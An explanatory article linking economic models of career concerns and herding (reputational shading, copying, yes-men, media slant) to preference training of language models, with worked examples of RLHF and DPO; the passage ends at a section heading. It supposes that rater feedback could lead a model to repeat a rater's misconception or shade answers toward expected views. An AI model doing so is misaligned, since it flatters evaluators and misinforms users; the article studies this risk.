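# Do preference-trained AI models herd toward safe answers? Career concerns, analyst herding and human feedback

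## Career concerns, herding and preference training explained

Career concerns are the incentives that arise when people's future rewards depend on how able others think they are. Economists use the idea to explain why forecasters, fund managers and executives sometimes go along with a view that their own evidence contradicts. This is one of several behaviours economists call herding. AI developers now train language models partly on people's judgements of which answer is better, which raises the question of whether the models herd in a similar way.

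Suppose an analyst's evidence, taken together, points to economic growth of 4% next year. Everyone else expects 2%, including the clients who decide whether to keep paying for the forecasts. The clients cannot see the analyst's evidence, and next year's figures are a long way off. Since everything they know points to 2%, they may well suspect that a forecast of 4% is a mistake rather than an insight, but they would not suspect a forecast of 2.5%.

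Suppose a language model is asked whether people use only a tenth of their brains. Its training text contains plenty of evidence against this popular belief, but the rater, the person who judges which of the model's answers is better, holds it. The rater may then prefer an answer that repeats the belief to one that corrects it, and training would make answers that repeat it more common.

In both cases, the evaluator lacks the evidence and gives the reward before the truth is known or without checking it. The question is whether this pushes answers toward what the evaluator already expected. A private signal is evidence that the forecaster or model has and the evaluator lacks. The common prior is what everyone, including the evaluator, expects before anyone reports a private signal.

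### Career concerns

The Finnish economist Bengt Holmström gave the idea its standard form in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). In Holmström's model a worker's output in each period is a sum:

output = ability + effort + noise

Employers see the worker's output but not its parts. At the start, nobody knows the worker's ability, including the worker. Hermalin and Weisbach (2008) make the same assumption in *Information Disclosure and Corporate Governance*, noting that no one is born knowing whether they will make a good executive. The worker gets no bonus for this year's output. Employers compete for the worker, so next year's pay depends on what they believe about the worker's ability.

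Suppose employers expected an output of 100 and see 110. They put part of the extra ten down to ability and part to luck. If their earlier belief about ability has precision τ (one divided by its variance) and the new evidence has precision q, they raise their estimate of ability by a fraction q/(q + τ) of the extra ten. If the two precisions are equal, the estimate rises by five.

So an extra unit of effort that nobody expected would raise the worker's reputation, and next year's pay, by half a unit. But employers expect the worker to make this effort and subtract it before they judge ability. The worker ends up working hard without seeming more able, but cannot stop, because slacking would now look like low ability. Unless ability itself keeps changing, a case Holmström also covers, the incentive weakens as the worker's record grows, because each new result changes employers' estimate of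 ability less.

Nothing here makes anyone timid. Reputation makes the worker work. Holmström's general conclusion is that career motives can do good or harm, depending on how well the worker's gain from a better reputation lines up with the firm's financial return. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems*, fixed some errors in the mathematics and found the results qualitatively the same.)

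The harm is easier to see when the worker chooses a project or a report instead of a level of effort. Hermalin and Weisbach extend the model to chief executives and show that executives' concern for how others perceive them can lead them to act against the owners' interests. In their models, this problem gets worse as the owners' information becomes more precise, so giving the evaluator more information does not always help. Forecasters face a similar choice about what to report. Clients infer a forecaster's ability from the forecast itself, which can lead the forecaster to move it toward the common prior.

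### Preference training

A language model first learns to predict a large amount of text, some of it correct and some of it wrong. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why this is not enough. Developers want a model to know about a misconception that half the population holds, but not to assert it in half its answers. Preference training uses comparisons to select among the answers the model could give. Its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works as follows.

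1. Developers give the model a prompt and sample two or more answers. The model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning already, a stage in which it learns to imitate good answers.
2. A rater compares the answers and picks the better one.
3. Developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score, so that its scores predict the raters' choices.
4. They then optimise the language model against the reward model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

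The third step needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A gap of one means 73%, and a gap of two 88%.

In the fourth step, the model maximises its average score minus β times its distance from the starting model, where β is a number the developers set. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was fitted to, and because the language model could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring replies. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score.

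In principle, a small β can turn a slight preference among raters into a near-certainty in the model. Suppose the starting model gives a conventional answer and an unconventional one equally often, and raters prefer the conventional one 60% of the time. With β at 1, the ideal trained model gives the conventional answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, it gives that answer 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this ideal solution.

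Early RLHF used modest amounts of data. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made the method standard, used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final optimisation, according to Lambert's *Training Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains on the same comparisons without a reward model. The ideal trained model would raise or lower an answer's probability according to its reward, so the reward can be worked out from the change in probability relative to the starting model. Putting that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a single loss on pairs of answers. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 6*, this merges the third and fourth steps into one. Each update favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, and the update is larger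 when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. If raters lean toward the expected answer, DPO trains the model to do the same, just as training with a reward model would.

The chosen answer in a comparison is often just the better of the two on offer, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, and both may be wrong. A comparison also need not record anyone's opinion. In mathematics, developers can automatically pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and a model trained on those pairs gains nothing by agreeing with a rater's beliefs.

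Two other kinds of training differ from preference training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples instead of learning from comparisons between answers. It can pick up conventional opinions this way, but they come from the examples, not from anyone's approval. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a constraint is satisfied, and the reward depends on the result. The nearest human equivalent is an analyst whose pay depends only on how accurate the forecasts prove once the actual figures are in.

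Most current models are trained with a mixture of methods. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from the single InstructGPT pipeline, through open recipes in 2024 that ran supervised fine-tuning, DPO and verifiable rewards in turn, to 2025, when large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems became central. In several 2026 recipes, developers train specialist models separately and then merge their skills into one model. Developers still use preference judgements. For example, the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, mixed verifiable rewards with preference reward models. Because the methods are mixed, a cautious answer from a finished model is weak evidence about preference training. Comparing the same model before and after the preference stage gives better evidence.

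### What "playing safe" can mean

People who say a model plays safe may mean any of five behaviours. The invented examples here all use the growth forecast, in which the evidence available to the model justifies a forecast of 4% and the common prior is 2%.

- Shading is reporting something closer to the common prior, or to the consensus, than one's own evidence warrants. (The consensus is the average or majority of other people's visible forecasts or answers, including a market price.) A model that sees nobody else's forecast replies, "Growth will be 2.5%." It has copied no one, and it expresses no doubt.
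- Copying is changing an answer because others' answers are visible, beyond what those answers are worth as evidence. A model sees a set of forecasts that average 2%, among them one of 6% from a famous bank. It moves from 4% to 6%, although the bank worked from figures the model already had. This takes it away from both the common prior and the consensus, so it has copied without shading.
- Convergence means that answers or errors resemble one another, whatever the cause. Ten models separately receive the same statistics and all reply 4%. None of them has shaded or copied. If the statistics are faulty, all ten will be wrong by the same amount.
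- Verbal hedging is wording that expresses doubt or avoids commitment. "Forecasts like this often miss, but the best estimate is 4%" is hedged, and the number is the one the evidence supports.
- Refusal is declining to answer. "I can't predict economic growth" contains no forecast, so there is nothing in it to shade and no estimate to hedge.

One reply can also combine them, which the phrase "playing safe" obscures. For example, "Growth will certainly be 2.5%" is conventional in content but overconfident in tone. A forecaster can also make the opposite error, called exaggeration or anti-herding, by moving further from the common prior or consensus than the evidence warrants. A forecast of 5.5% would be an example.

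Shading is much harder to establish than convergence. Researchers can measure convergence by comparing answers, but to identify shading they have to know what the model's evidence warranted. Convergence doesn't prove shading, as the ten models in the example show.

### Informational herding

People can also move toward what others say simply because those others may know something they don't. Economists call this informational herding, and it can happen even when nobody is evaluating them and they have no reputation at stake.

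*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates herding with 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone initially thinks restaurant A is slightly more likely to be the better one, 51% to 49%. Each person also gets a private signal of equal quality, and 99 of the 100 signals favour B. The one person whose signal favours A happens to choose first, and goes to A. The second person infers that signal, which cancels their own signal for B, so they fall back on the initial 51% and also choose A. They would have chosen A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and faces the same decision as the second. All 100 end up in A, even though their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better.

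Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, define an information cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice no longer depends on their private signal. In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt something. The odds are even at the outset, and a coin toss settles ties. If Ann and Bob both adopt, Carol should adopt even when her own signal is against it.

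If each signal is right 70% of the time, Carol is only about 57% sure that adopting is correct, so a little new public information can overturn a cascade. Under the same assumptions, roughly one such line of people in four settles on the wrong choice. If people could see one another's signals as well as their actions, they would eventually settle on the right one.

Banerjee's diners keep the whole benefit of choosing well, and they would choose the same way if nobody were watching. Banerjee contrasts them with the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), who are rewarded for convincing someone else that they are right. These managers may ignore what they know and mimic other managers to protect their reputations. The two kinds of herd can look identical from outside. Most real cases probably mix them, and Bikhchandani and colleagues make much the same point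 about applications of their theory.

For the analyst, the difference depends on how much evidence is behind the other forecasts. Suppose the 4% came only from the analyst's own evidence, and the forecasters at 2% had independent evidence of equal quality. Then 3% is the honest forecast, and moving to it is neither shading nor copying. But if those forecasters all took the 2% from a single early report, their agreement should count about as much as that one report, however many of them there are. The same problem arises when a language model encounters one claim in a hundred documents. The model can give the repetition too much weight even if no rater rewarded it for agreeing.

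## How concern for reputation pulls a forecast toward the common expectation

If everyone has good grounds to expect growth of 2%, and an analyst has equally strong evidence of their own for 4%, the analyst should forecast 3%. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) presents a model in which the analyst has a reason to report 2.5% instead, solely to look better informed. The analyst has this motive even with nobody to copy and with clients who eventually see the true figure.

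### The model

The model has one forecaster and an audience of clients and employers, which economists call the market. Both begin with a common prior about x, the quantity the forecaster has to predict. This prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and precision ν. A high ν means everyone is already fairly sure what x will be.

The forecaster then receives a private signal s, which equals x plus random noise of precision τ, and announces a forecast f. Later the market sees the true x and judges the forecaster's talent.

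Talent here means the precision of the forecaster's signals. As in Holmström's model, nobody knows it at the start, and τ is what everyone expects it to be. Because a talented forecaster's signals tend to fall close to the truth, comparing s with x would help the market judge talent, but the market never sees s and has to infer it from the forecast.

An honest forecaster reports the average of the prior mean and the signal, weighted by their precisions:

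$$f_{\text{honest}} = \mu + H(s-\mu), \qquad H = \frac{\tau}{\tau+\nu}$$

H is the weight an honest forecast gives the signal. In the growth example, μ is 2, s is 4, and both precisions are 1, so H is one half and the honest forecast is 3.0.

### Why the forecaster shades

Suppose the market takes forecasts at face value. It can then run the honest formula backwards to recover the signal:

$$\hat{s} = \mu + \frac{f-\mu}{H}$$

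The market infers a signal of 4 from a forecast of 3. When the growth figure comes out, the market will compare it with that 4, and the smaller the gap, the more talented the analyst will seem.

Given everything the analyst knows, growth will probably be around 3, so a signal of 4 will probably look about one point too high. The analyst would rather the market believed the signal had been 3, the most likely outcome. A forecast of 2.5 would lead the market to infer that signal.

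In general, the forecaster wants the inferred signal to equal the honest forecast. Setting ŝ equal to μ + H(s − μ) and solving for f gives

$$f_{\text{shaded}} = \mu + H^2(s-\mu)$$

The forecaster applies the weight H twice, first to form an honest opinion and again to disguise the signal behind it. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) explain the motive in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*. Forecasters will seem even better informed than they are if they can convince the market that their predictions rest entirely on private evidence.

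The pull toward the prior has a limit. In this example, complete conformity would help the analyst's reputation no more than honesty would. With an honest forecast of 3, the expected squared gap between the inferred signal and the outcome is 1.5. Forecasting 2.5 reduces it to 0.5, but forecasting 2, as everyone else does, raises it back to 1.5.

The difference between the honest and shaded forecasts is H(1 − H)(s − μ). H depends only on the ratio of τ to ν, so making the signal four times as precise has the same effect on H as making the prior a quarter as precise. The table keeps μ at 2, s at 4 and ν at 1, and varies τ, the precision of the signal.

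| Signal precision τ | H | Honest forecast | Shaded forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3.60 | 3.28 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 3.98 | 3.96 | 0.02 |

Shading disappears as H approaches 1, either because the signal has no noise or because the prior carries no information. A signal without noise equals the outcome, so the forecaster has no reason to expect it to look wrong. With an uninformative prior, the forecaster has nothing to average the signal with. In both cases the honest forecast is the signal itself, and the market draws the inference the forecaster wants without any shading.

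The difference is also small when the signal is poor, but only because a poor signal justifies little movement away from 2. Shading removes the largest share of that movement when the signal is poorest. An analyst with a τ of 0.25 gives up four fifths of the justified move, while one with a τ of 4 gives up a fifth.

The result also holds without the bell curves, which simplify the algebra. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) proved that the forecaster is tempted to shift the forecast toward the prior mean whenever the prior and the noise are both symmetric with a single peak and a signal closer to the truth is better evidence of talent. They also showed that honest reporting is stable when the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere on a circle, so that the prior favors no outcome.

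The temptation can differ with the kind of signal. In *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), a signal may be informative or pure noise, and the forecaster cannot tell which. If the prior strongly favours high values, the forecaster wants to claim a signal higher than the real one, whatever its value. Even a forecaster whose evidence already agreed with the common view would overstate the agreement.

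### What happens when the market expects shading

The example so far assumes a naive market. A market that understood the analyst's incentive would expect the weight H² and correct for it, inferring a signal of 4 from a forecast of 2.5. But the analyst would still want the market to infer 3, and so would have to forecast 2.25. If the market expected that too, the analyst would forecast 2.125. As this continues, the forecasts approach 2, where they would carry no information.

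No rule that assigns a different forecast to each signal is stable here. *Reputational cheap talk* proves a much more general version of this result. When signals vary continuously and carry information about talent, full honesty is unstable for nearly all priors and nearly all ways of valuing reputation.

Ottaviani and Sørensen describe an equilibrium, a situation in which the market's expectations about the forecaster are correct and the forecaster has no reason to depart from them. In this equilibrium, the forecaster reveals only whether the signal was above or below the prior mean of 2. A forecaster with a signal above 2 expects growth above 2, and so would rather have the market believe the signal was high than low. The opposite holds below 2, and a forecaster whose signal is exactly 2 is indifferent, so no forecaster gains by lying about which side of 2 the signal was on.

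If the forecaster puts each message into numbers, the natural choice is the average outcome among all the cases in which that message is sent:

$$\mu \pm H\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\frac{1}{\tau}+\frac{1}{\nu}\right)}$$

In the example, this gives about 2.56% for a high signal and 1.44% for a low one. Analysts with signals of 4 and 2.2 both forecast 2.56%, although their honest forecasts would be 3.0% and 2.1%. The first analyst's forecast is too low and the second's is too high, but these deviations cancel across all the analysts who forecast 2.56%. Growth averages 2.56% when they forecast it, so the messages are coarse but not biased toward the prior.

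Clients bear the loss. The next table gives the expected squared error for a client who relies on each kind of forecast in the example, averaged over all the signals an analyst might receive.

| What the client relies on | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| The common prior alone | 1.00 |
| The two-message forecast | 0.68 |
| The shaded forecast, taken at face value | 0.63 |
| The honest forecast | 0.50 |

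The naive client does slightly better than the sophisticated one because the shaded forecast, though too close to 2, still varies with the strength of the analyst's evidence, unlike the two-message forecast. A client who understood the shading without the analyst realising it would do best, because they could recover the honest figure by doubling the forecast's distance from 2.

In the model of *Professional advice*, no equilibrium has more than two messages. If the prior is strong enough, the forecaster cannot communicate anything, because they would lean the same way whatever their signal and the market would learn nothing from the forecast. Even when a two-message equilibrium exists, an uninformative one also exists, because if the market ignores all forecasts, the forecaster has no reason to make them informative.

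Whether forecasters shade toward the common expectation or become vague depends largely on their evaluators. They are likely to shade when evaluators take forecasts at face value, and to be vague about how strong their evidence is when evaluators see through shading. Even with sophisticated evaluators, forecasters may still shade somewhat if they have other motives too. Marinovic and colleagues show that forecasters who care about both reputation and winning an accuracy contest shade in equilibrium if reputation is the stronger motive. Vagueness is much harder to detect than shading, because a researcher would need the forecaster's private evidence to show that the forecast had left some of it out.

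### What the result depends on

The market in this model judges talent by inferring the analyst's signal. If it scored forecasts by their error instead, the analyst would have no incentive to shade. For an analyst with a signal of 4, the honest forecast of 3 has an expected squared error of 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the shaded forecast of 2.5, so an analyst paid according to that score would report 3.

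A small error doesn't prove that a forecaster is talented, though, because someone with no private evidence can produce respectable forecasts by repeating what everyone already expects. The market therefore tries to strip out the public part of the forecast and judge what is left. But the forecaster wants to use the public part to predict x well, so the two disagree about how much weight it should have.

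It also matters that forecasters don't know how talented they are. Those who knew they were talented would usually hold opinions further from the prior than other people's, and might exaggerate to show their talent. According to *Reputational cheap talk*, competing forecasters who want to seem abler than their rivals make the same reports as forecasters who only want to seem able, as long as the errors in their signals are independent and the rewards don't all go to whoever ends up with the highest reputation.

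### A laboratory test

Researchers studying real forecasts can rarely see what the forecaster knew. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) avoided this problem by giving people their private signals in a laboratory.

The experiment used urns of ten balls. Each ball had a coloured core, which represented the state of the world, hidden inside a coloured shell, which served as the signal. In the informative urn, every shell matched its core. In the uninformative urn, half the shells were blue and half were orange, regardless of the colours of the cores. The ball was equally likely to come from either urn, and neither player knew which.

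Before seeing the ball, one player, the reporter, chose either to report its shell color truthfully or to always report blue. The other player, the evaluator, saw the report and the ball's core, then estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher, and the evaluator earned more when it was more accurate.

The experimenters varied the strength of the common prior by making six of the ten cores in each urn blue in some rounds and eight in others. With six blue cores, an orange shell means there is a two-in-three chance the core is orange, so an honest report will probably be right. With eight, the core is still blue 57% of the time after an orange shell, so a reporter who wants to look informed does better to report blue.

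Honest reporting can therefore be an equilibrium with six blue cores, though always reporting blue is also an equilibrium. With eight, always reporting blue is the only equilibrium. The reporter has only two possible reports, so the game has no equivalent of a forecast of 2.5. It tests whether people abandon their evidence when the prior is strong, but it cannot show how far they would move a numerical forecast toward the prior.

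The experiment's 94 participants kept the same role for 64 rounds and met a randomly chosen partner in each. The main results come from the later rounds with each prior, when players had some experience. Reporters chose the truthful plan 49% of the time with six blue cores and 37% with eight. The effect of the prior was in the predicted direction and statistically significant.

The levels of honesty fit the theory less well. Reporters were sometimes honest with eight blue cores, where the theory allows no honesty. With six, the theory allows complete honesty, but reporters were sometimes dishonest, even though complete honesty would have earned them slightly more given how the evaluators behaved.

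Reporters also varied widely, which the averages don't show. About 41% misreported most of the time under both priors, and 30% were mostly truthful under both, perhaps because they disliked lying. Only 15% switched with the prior, reporting truthfully with six blue cores and misreporting with eight. With eight blue cores, where the theory's prediction was clearest, reporters moved closer to it with experience, as the share of truthful plans fell from 44% in the earlier rounds to 37% in the later ones.

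The evaluators departed from theory more clearly. When eight cores were blue, they reacted more to whether a blue report proved right, although they should have reacted less because a blue report means less when reporters often misreport. The table compares their average estimates with those of an ideal evaluator who knew how often reporters in the experiment were truthful.

| Estimated chance that the urn was informative | Six blue cores | Eight blue cores |
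|---|---|---|
| Blue report proved right: actual evaluators | 54% | 56% |
| Blue report proved right: ideal evaluator | 57% | 55% |
| Blue report proved wrong: actual evaluators | 35% | 30% |
| Blue report proved wrong: ideal evaluator | 40% | 44% |

The large discrepancy is in the last two figures of the right-hand column. With eight blue cores, a wrong blue report often came from a reporter who had seen orange but gone along with the prior, so it gave little information about the urn. Evaluators punished it as if the reporter had honestly reported a bad signal. Meloso and colleagues found that the pattern fits people who take accuracy as a sign of honesty and inaccuracy as a sign of lying. This mistake made misreporting less attractive than it would have been with ideal evaluators, but misreporting still scored about ten points higher than honest reporting on the evaluators' 100-point scale.

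In further sessions, the experimenters replaced the evaluators with computer programs. When the program treated every report as truthful, the share of truthful plans rose to about 66% with six blue cores and hardly changed with eight. When the program started with no assumption about reporters' honesty and learned from experience, reporters behaved much as they had with human evaluators. They misreported nearly half the time early on, so the program never rated their honesty high enough to make truthful reporting clearly worthwhile.

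In the growth example, the analyst could gain by shading the forecast part of the way toward 2 because the market believed it was honest. Here, a reporter holding an orange ball can only report orange or blue. When orange is the more likely core, an evaluator who believes the report gives the reporter good reason to tell the truth.

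## When reputation leads to copying, pleasing the evaluator or exaggerating

The forecaster in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model works alone, doesn't know how talented they are, and faces clients who eventually learn the true figure. Other economists have changed these conditions. In some of their models people copy a colleague or defer to a boss, and in others they exaggerate.

### Copying to share the blame

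Scharfstein and Stein consider two managers who decide in turn whether to make the same kind of investment. Each manager is either able or not, and nobody, including the manager, knows which. Each gets a private signal about whether the investment will succeed, but the signal is noise unless the manager is able. The second manager sees what the first one chose. Later, employers see both choices and learn whether the investment was good. Both managers care only about how able employers then think they are.

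The model's main assumption is that able managers tend to receive the same signal. They "observe a piece of the same truth", while the less able observe unrelated noise (Moreno de Barreda, 2011, *Reputational Herding*). Agreement between two managers is therefore a sign that both are able, even when they turn out to be wrong.

Suppose half of all managers are able. Two able managers always receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time. A less able manager's signal is right 50% of the time. If the market believes both managers follow their own signals, it will estimate the chance that the second manager is able as follows.

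| | Second manager agreed with the first | Second manager disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Second manager was right | 65% | 53% |
| Second manager was wrong | 46% | 13% |

The market started at 50%, so a shared mistake costs the second manager four points and a lone mistake costs 37.

Suppose the first manager declines to invest, but the second manager's signal is favourable. The two signals cancel out, so if success and failure were equally likely to begin with, they still are. The second manager can then expect a reputation of 33% from investing and about 56% from declining. Even if the evidence as a whole favours investing, with a 60% chance of success, copying the first manager still gives a higher expected reputation, at 54% compared with 37% for investing.

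Once the market expects the second manager to copy the first, it learns nothing from their choice, and their reputation stays at 50%. Moreno de Barreda points out that a second manager who always does the opposite of the first is also mathematically possible, because managers care only about what the market infers from their choice.

In a comment published in 2000, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this herding does not require able managers' errors to be correlated, although Scharfstein and Stein had believed it did. If the signals are independent, the market judges the second manager on their own record. Their reputation is then 62% if they were right and 29% if they were wrong, whatever the first manager did. When success and failure are equally likely, the second manager has nothing to gain or lose by copying. Scharfstein and Stein had assumed that managers learn nothing about their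 own ability from a signal, which in this example is true only at exactly even odds.

At any other odds, herding can return. Suppose the chance of success is 60%, the first manager invests and the second has an unfavourable signal. The two signals cancel, so the chance of success is still 60%. Investing gives the second manager an expected reputation of 48% and declining gives 42%, so they invest whatever their signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that in a long enough line of managers with independent signals, herding is certain to occur eventually.

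In the version with independent signals, the second manager backs the outcome that is more likely on all the evidence, as Banerjee's diners do. This is wasteful only if that outcome isn't worth betting on, for example because failure would cost twice as much as success would earn. In the version with correlated signals, agreement is itself rewarded, so the second manager may back the less likely outcome. Only correlation could make managers match each other's choices on unrelated projects, where one manager's choice gives no evidence about the other's project. Ottaviani and Sørensen doubt that signals about unrelated projects would be correlated in this way.

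### Pleasing the evaluator

In both versions, the market learns the outcome before it judges. But investors set today's share price before they know the outcome. *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* (Brandenburger and Polak, 1996) shows that managers who care about that price may choose what the market already thinks they should, even when their own better information favors a different choice.

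Suppose, for example, that a manager and the firm's investors both start out thinking there is a 60% chance that the firm should expand at home and a 40% chance that it should expand abroad. The manager then gets private evidence that favours going abroad, of a kind that is right 70% of the time. This raises the probability that going abroad is the right choice to 61%. If investors trusted managers to follow their evidence, they would be 61% confident in a decision to go abroad. But they would be 78% confident in a decision to expand at home, because they would infer that the manager's evidence agreed with what they already thought, so a manager who wants a high share price expands at home.

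Investors who recognised this would have less confidence in decisions to stay at home. In one stable outcome, 91% of the managers whose evidence favours going abroad stay at home anyway. Investors are then 61% confident in either decision, so no manager can raise the share price by switching.

Brandenburger and Polak show that the market's prejudice may survive however many privately informed firms face a similar decision. They also find that pursuing a high share price wastes more information than herding among profit-maximising firms. In that kind of herding, the first to decide still acts on their own signal, as the first diner does in Banerjee's model.

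The evaluator may also have a private opinion. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993), workers conform to their supervisors' opinions because the firm judges their performance subjectively. The economist Robin Hanson sets out the basic model in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A boss wants an employee to work hard at estimating some quantity whose true value nobody will ever learn. The boss has only a rough estimate to compare with the employee's, so the boss pays more when the two are closer.

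This works well as long as the employee knows nothing about the boss's estimate. In the growth example, an analyst with a signal of 4 expects growth of 3. The analyst therefore also expects the boss's evidence to point to about 3, so forecasting 3 is both honest and profitable.

Suppose the analyst then learns that the boss's evidence, which is half as precise as the analyst's own, points to 2. Giving that evidence its proper weight lowers the honest forecast to 2.8, but the analyst earns most by forecasting 2. If the boss's evidence had pointed to 6, the honest forecast would have been 3.6 and the most profitable one 6. A yes-man moves toward the evaluator's opinion even when that is away from the common prior.

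If the boss stopped paying for agreement, the employee would have little reason to gather evidence. Prendergast finds that firms may still do best to give up incentive pay to keep workers honest, and that the urge to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised.

Hanson thinks the model misses something about real yes-men. In the model, a boss should hide their opinion until the last moment and discourage employees from comparing estimates, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their views clear. Hanson suggests that these bosses want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. In the second case, the boss gains from the conformity too, so nobody in the chain of command has much reason to end it.

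In Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), the evaluators are readers who want accurate news but can't tell which media firms are good at finding it. A report that contradicts what they firmly believe looks more likely to be a mistake, so a firm that wants to seem reliable slants its news toward their beliefs. This happens even if readers don't enjoy having their beliefs confirmed.

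Suppose half of all newspapers are always right and the other half are right 70% of the time. Readers think there is an 80% chance that a new factory is safe. If they assume that every newspaper reports its evidence honestly, a report that the factory is safe raises their estimate of the chance that the paper is always right from 50% to 56%. A report that it is unsafe lowers the estimate to 34%. For readers in another town who are 80% sure that the factory is dangerous, the effects are reversed. Two newspapers with identical evidence could therefore print opposite stories, each matching what its own readers already believe.

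In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, newspapers slant their reports less when readers are likely to learn the truth from another source. A newspaper has little to gain by slanting football results, for example, because readers can easily check them. Competition can help in this way, since a rival newspaper may expose the error.

### Avoiding the test

Sometimes advice determines whether anyone will learn the truth. If an adviser persuades investors not to fund a start-up, nobody will find out whether it would have succeeded. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) gives two other examples: a film critic can keep readers from seeing a film, and a referee can keep a paper out of a journal.

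In their model, an expert receives a private signal about whether a product or firm is good, then recommends it or advises against it. The audience is more likely to learn the truth if the advice leaves it optimistic, because more people then try the product or fund the firm. The expert doesn't know their own ability and wants the audience to think it is high.

Suppose everyone gives a start-up a 40% chance of success, and an adviser's signals are right 70% of the time. A favourable signal raises the chance to 61%. If the adviser then recommends the start-up, investors fund it and see whether it succeeds, so the adviser has a 61% chance of being proved right. If the adviser recommends against it, investors don't fund it and can judge the advice only by how plausible it seemed. Investors who trust the adviser to report signals honestly will be 78% sure that the advice was right. The adviser's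 reputation therefore gains more from recommending against a start-up that will probably succeed.

In the same model, whether honest advice is possible depends heavily on whether the audience learns the truth. With an adviser who is right 70% of the time, it is possible in the following cases.

| When the audience learns the truth | Common prior at which the adviser can be honest |
|---|---|
| Always | 30% to 70% chance of success |
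| Only after a recommendation to invest | 50% to 70% |
| Never | Exactly 50% |

In the middle row, the adviser can still be honest about projects that people already favour, but can no longer speak up credibly for unpopular ones. Camara and Dupuis call this a barrier to entry because it protects established firms from newcomers.

A better reputation can make the problem worse. Suppose investors will fund any start-up that they think has at least a one-in-four chance of success. If they believe an adviser is right 65% of the time, negative advice lowers a 40% chance only to 26%. They still fund the start-up and find out whether the advice was right, so this adviser can be honest. If they believe the adviser is right 70% of the time, negative advice lowers the chance to 22% and they don't fund it. This adviser can therefore avoid being tested by giving negative advice. Camara and Dupuis call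 this the guru effect.

Adding a second expert makes honest advice easier when one expert could otherwise prevent the test, because an expert with a favourable signal expects the other to have one too and to recommend the project. When neither expert could prevent the test alone, competition makes honest advice harder, because two negative opinions together might prevent it.

### Exaggerating to show ability

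The discussion so far has assumed that people don't know their own ability. Those who do know it, or think they do, may want to stand out. In the growth example, a forecaster whose signals have a precision of 4 should give them more weight than one whose signals have a precision of 0.25, so the better forecaster's honest forecasts lie twice as far from the common prior of 2 on average. An evaluator who knows this will take a bold forecast as a sign of talent, which gives the weaker forecaster a reason to be bold too.

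Prendergast and Stole's *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996) follows a manager of this kind through a series of decisions. The manager knows how good their information is, and the market judges them by how strongly they respond to new information. At first the manager overreacts in order to look well informed. Later, a large change would suggest that the earlier decisions rested on poor evidence, so the manager changes too little.

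In Brett Trueman's 1994 model, financial analysts also know their own ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment adapts the idea to a forecaster with only two possible reports. Able forecasters report their signals honestly. The others have no real evidence, so their honest report would always be the outcome that was more likely in advance. But if they always gave that report, anyone who predicted the less likely outcome would be recognised as able, so the less able forecasters would want to predict it too.

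Suppose the more likely outcome has a 60% chance, half the forecasters are able, and able forecasters' signals are right 80% of the time. Only the less able forecasters then exaggerate. They predict the less likely outcome 43% of the time without any evidence for it, almost as often as able forecasters predict it.

In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu find a similar motive inside organisations. People tend to follow an instruction because it contains information, even when their own evidence contradicts it. But if only they know how accurate their evidence is, they may disobey to appear capable.

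Most people know something about their ability without being sure of it. Avery and Chevalier (1999) gave the second of Scharfstein and Stein's managers partial knowledge of this kind. With the numbers used earlier and even odds of success, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas divide managers who have had some private sign that they are able into three groups:

- If the sign puts their chance of being able below 55%, they copy the first manager whether or not able managers' signals are correlated.
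- Between 55% and 67%, they copy only if the signals are correlated.
- Above 67%, they are confident enough to disagree in either case.

Once confident managers disagree with the first manager, disagreement becomes a sign of confidence. Some managers who have no private reason for confidence then disagree too, even when the evidence doesn't justify it.

Avery and Chevalier conclude that managers should copy others early in their careers, when they know little about their own ability, and contradict them later. Prendergast and Stole predict that managers instead start out bold and become cautious. Their prediction differs because they assume that beginners already know how good their information is and that veterans have a record of past decisions to protect.

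### Exaggerating to win

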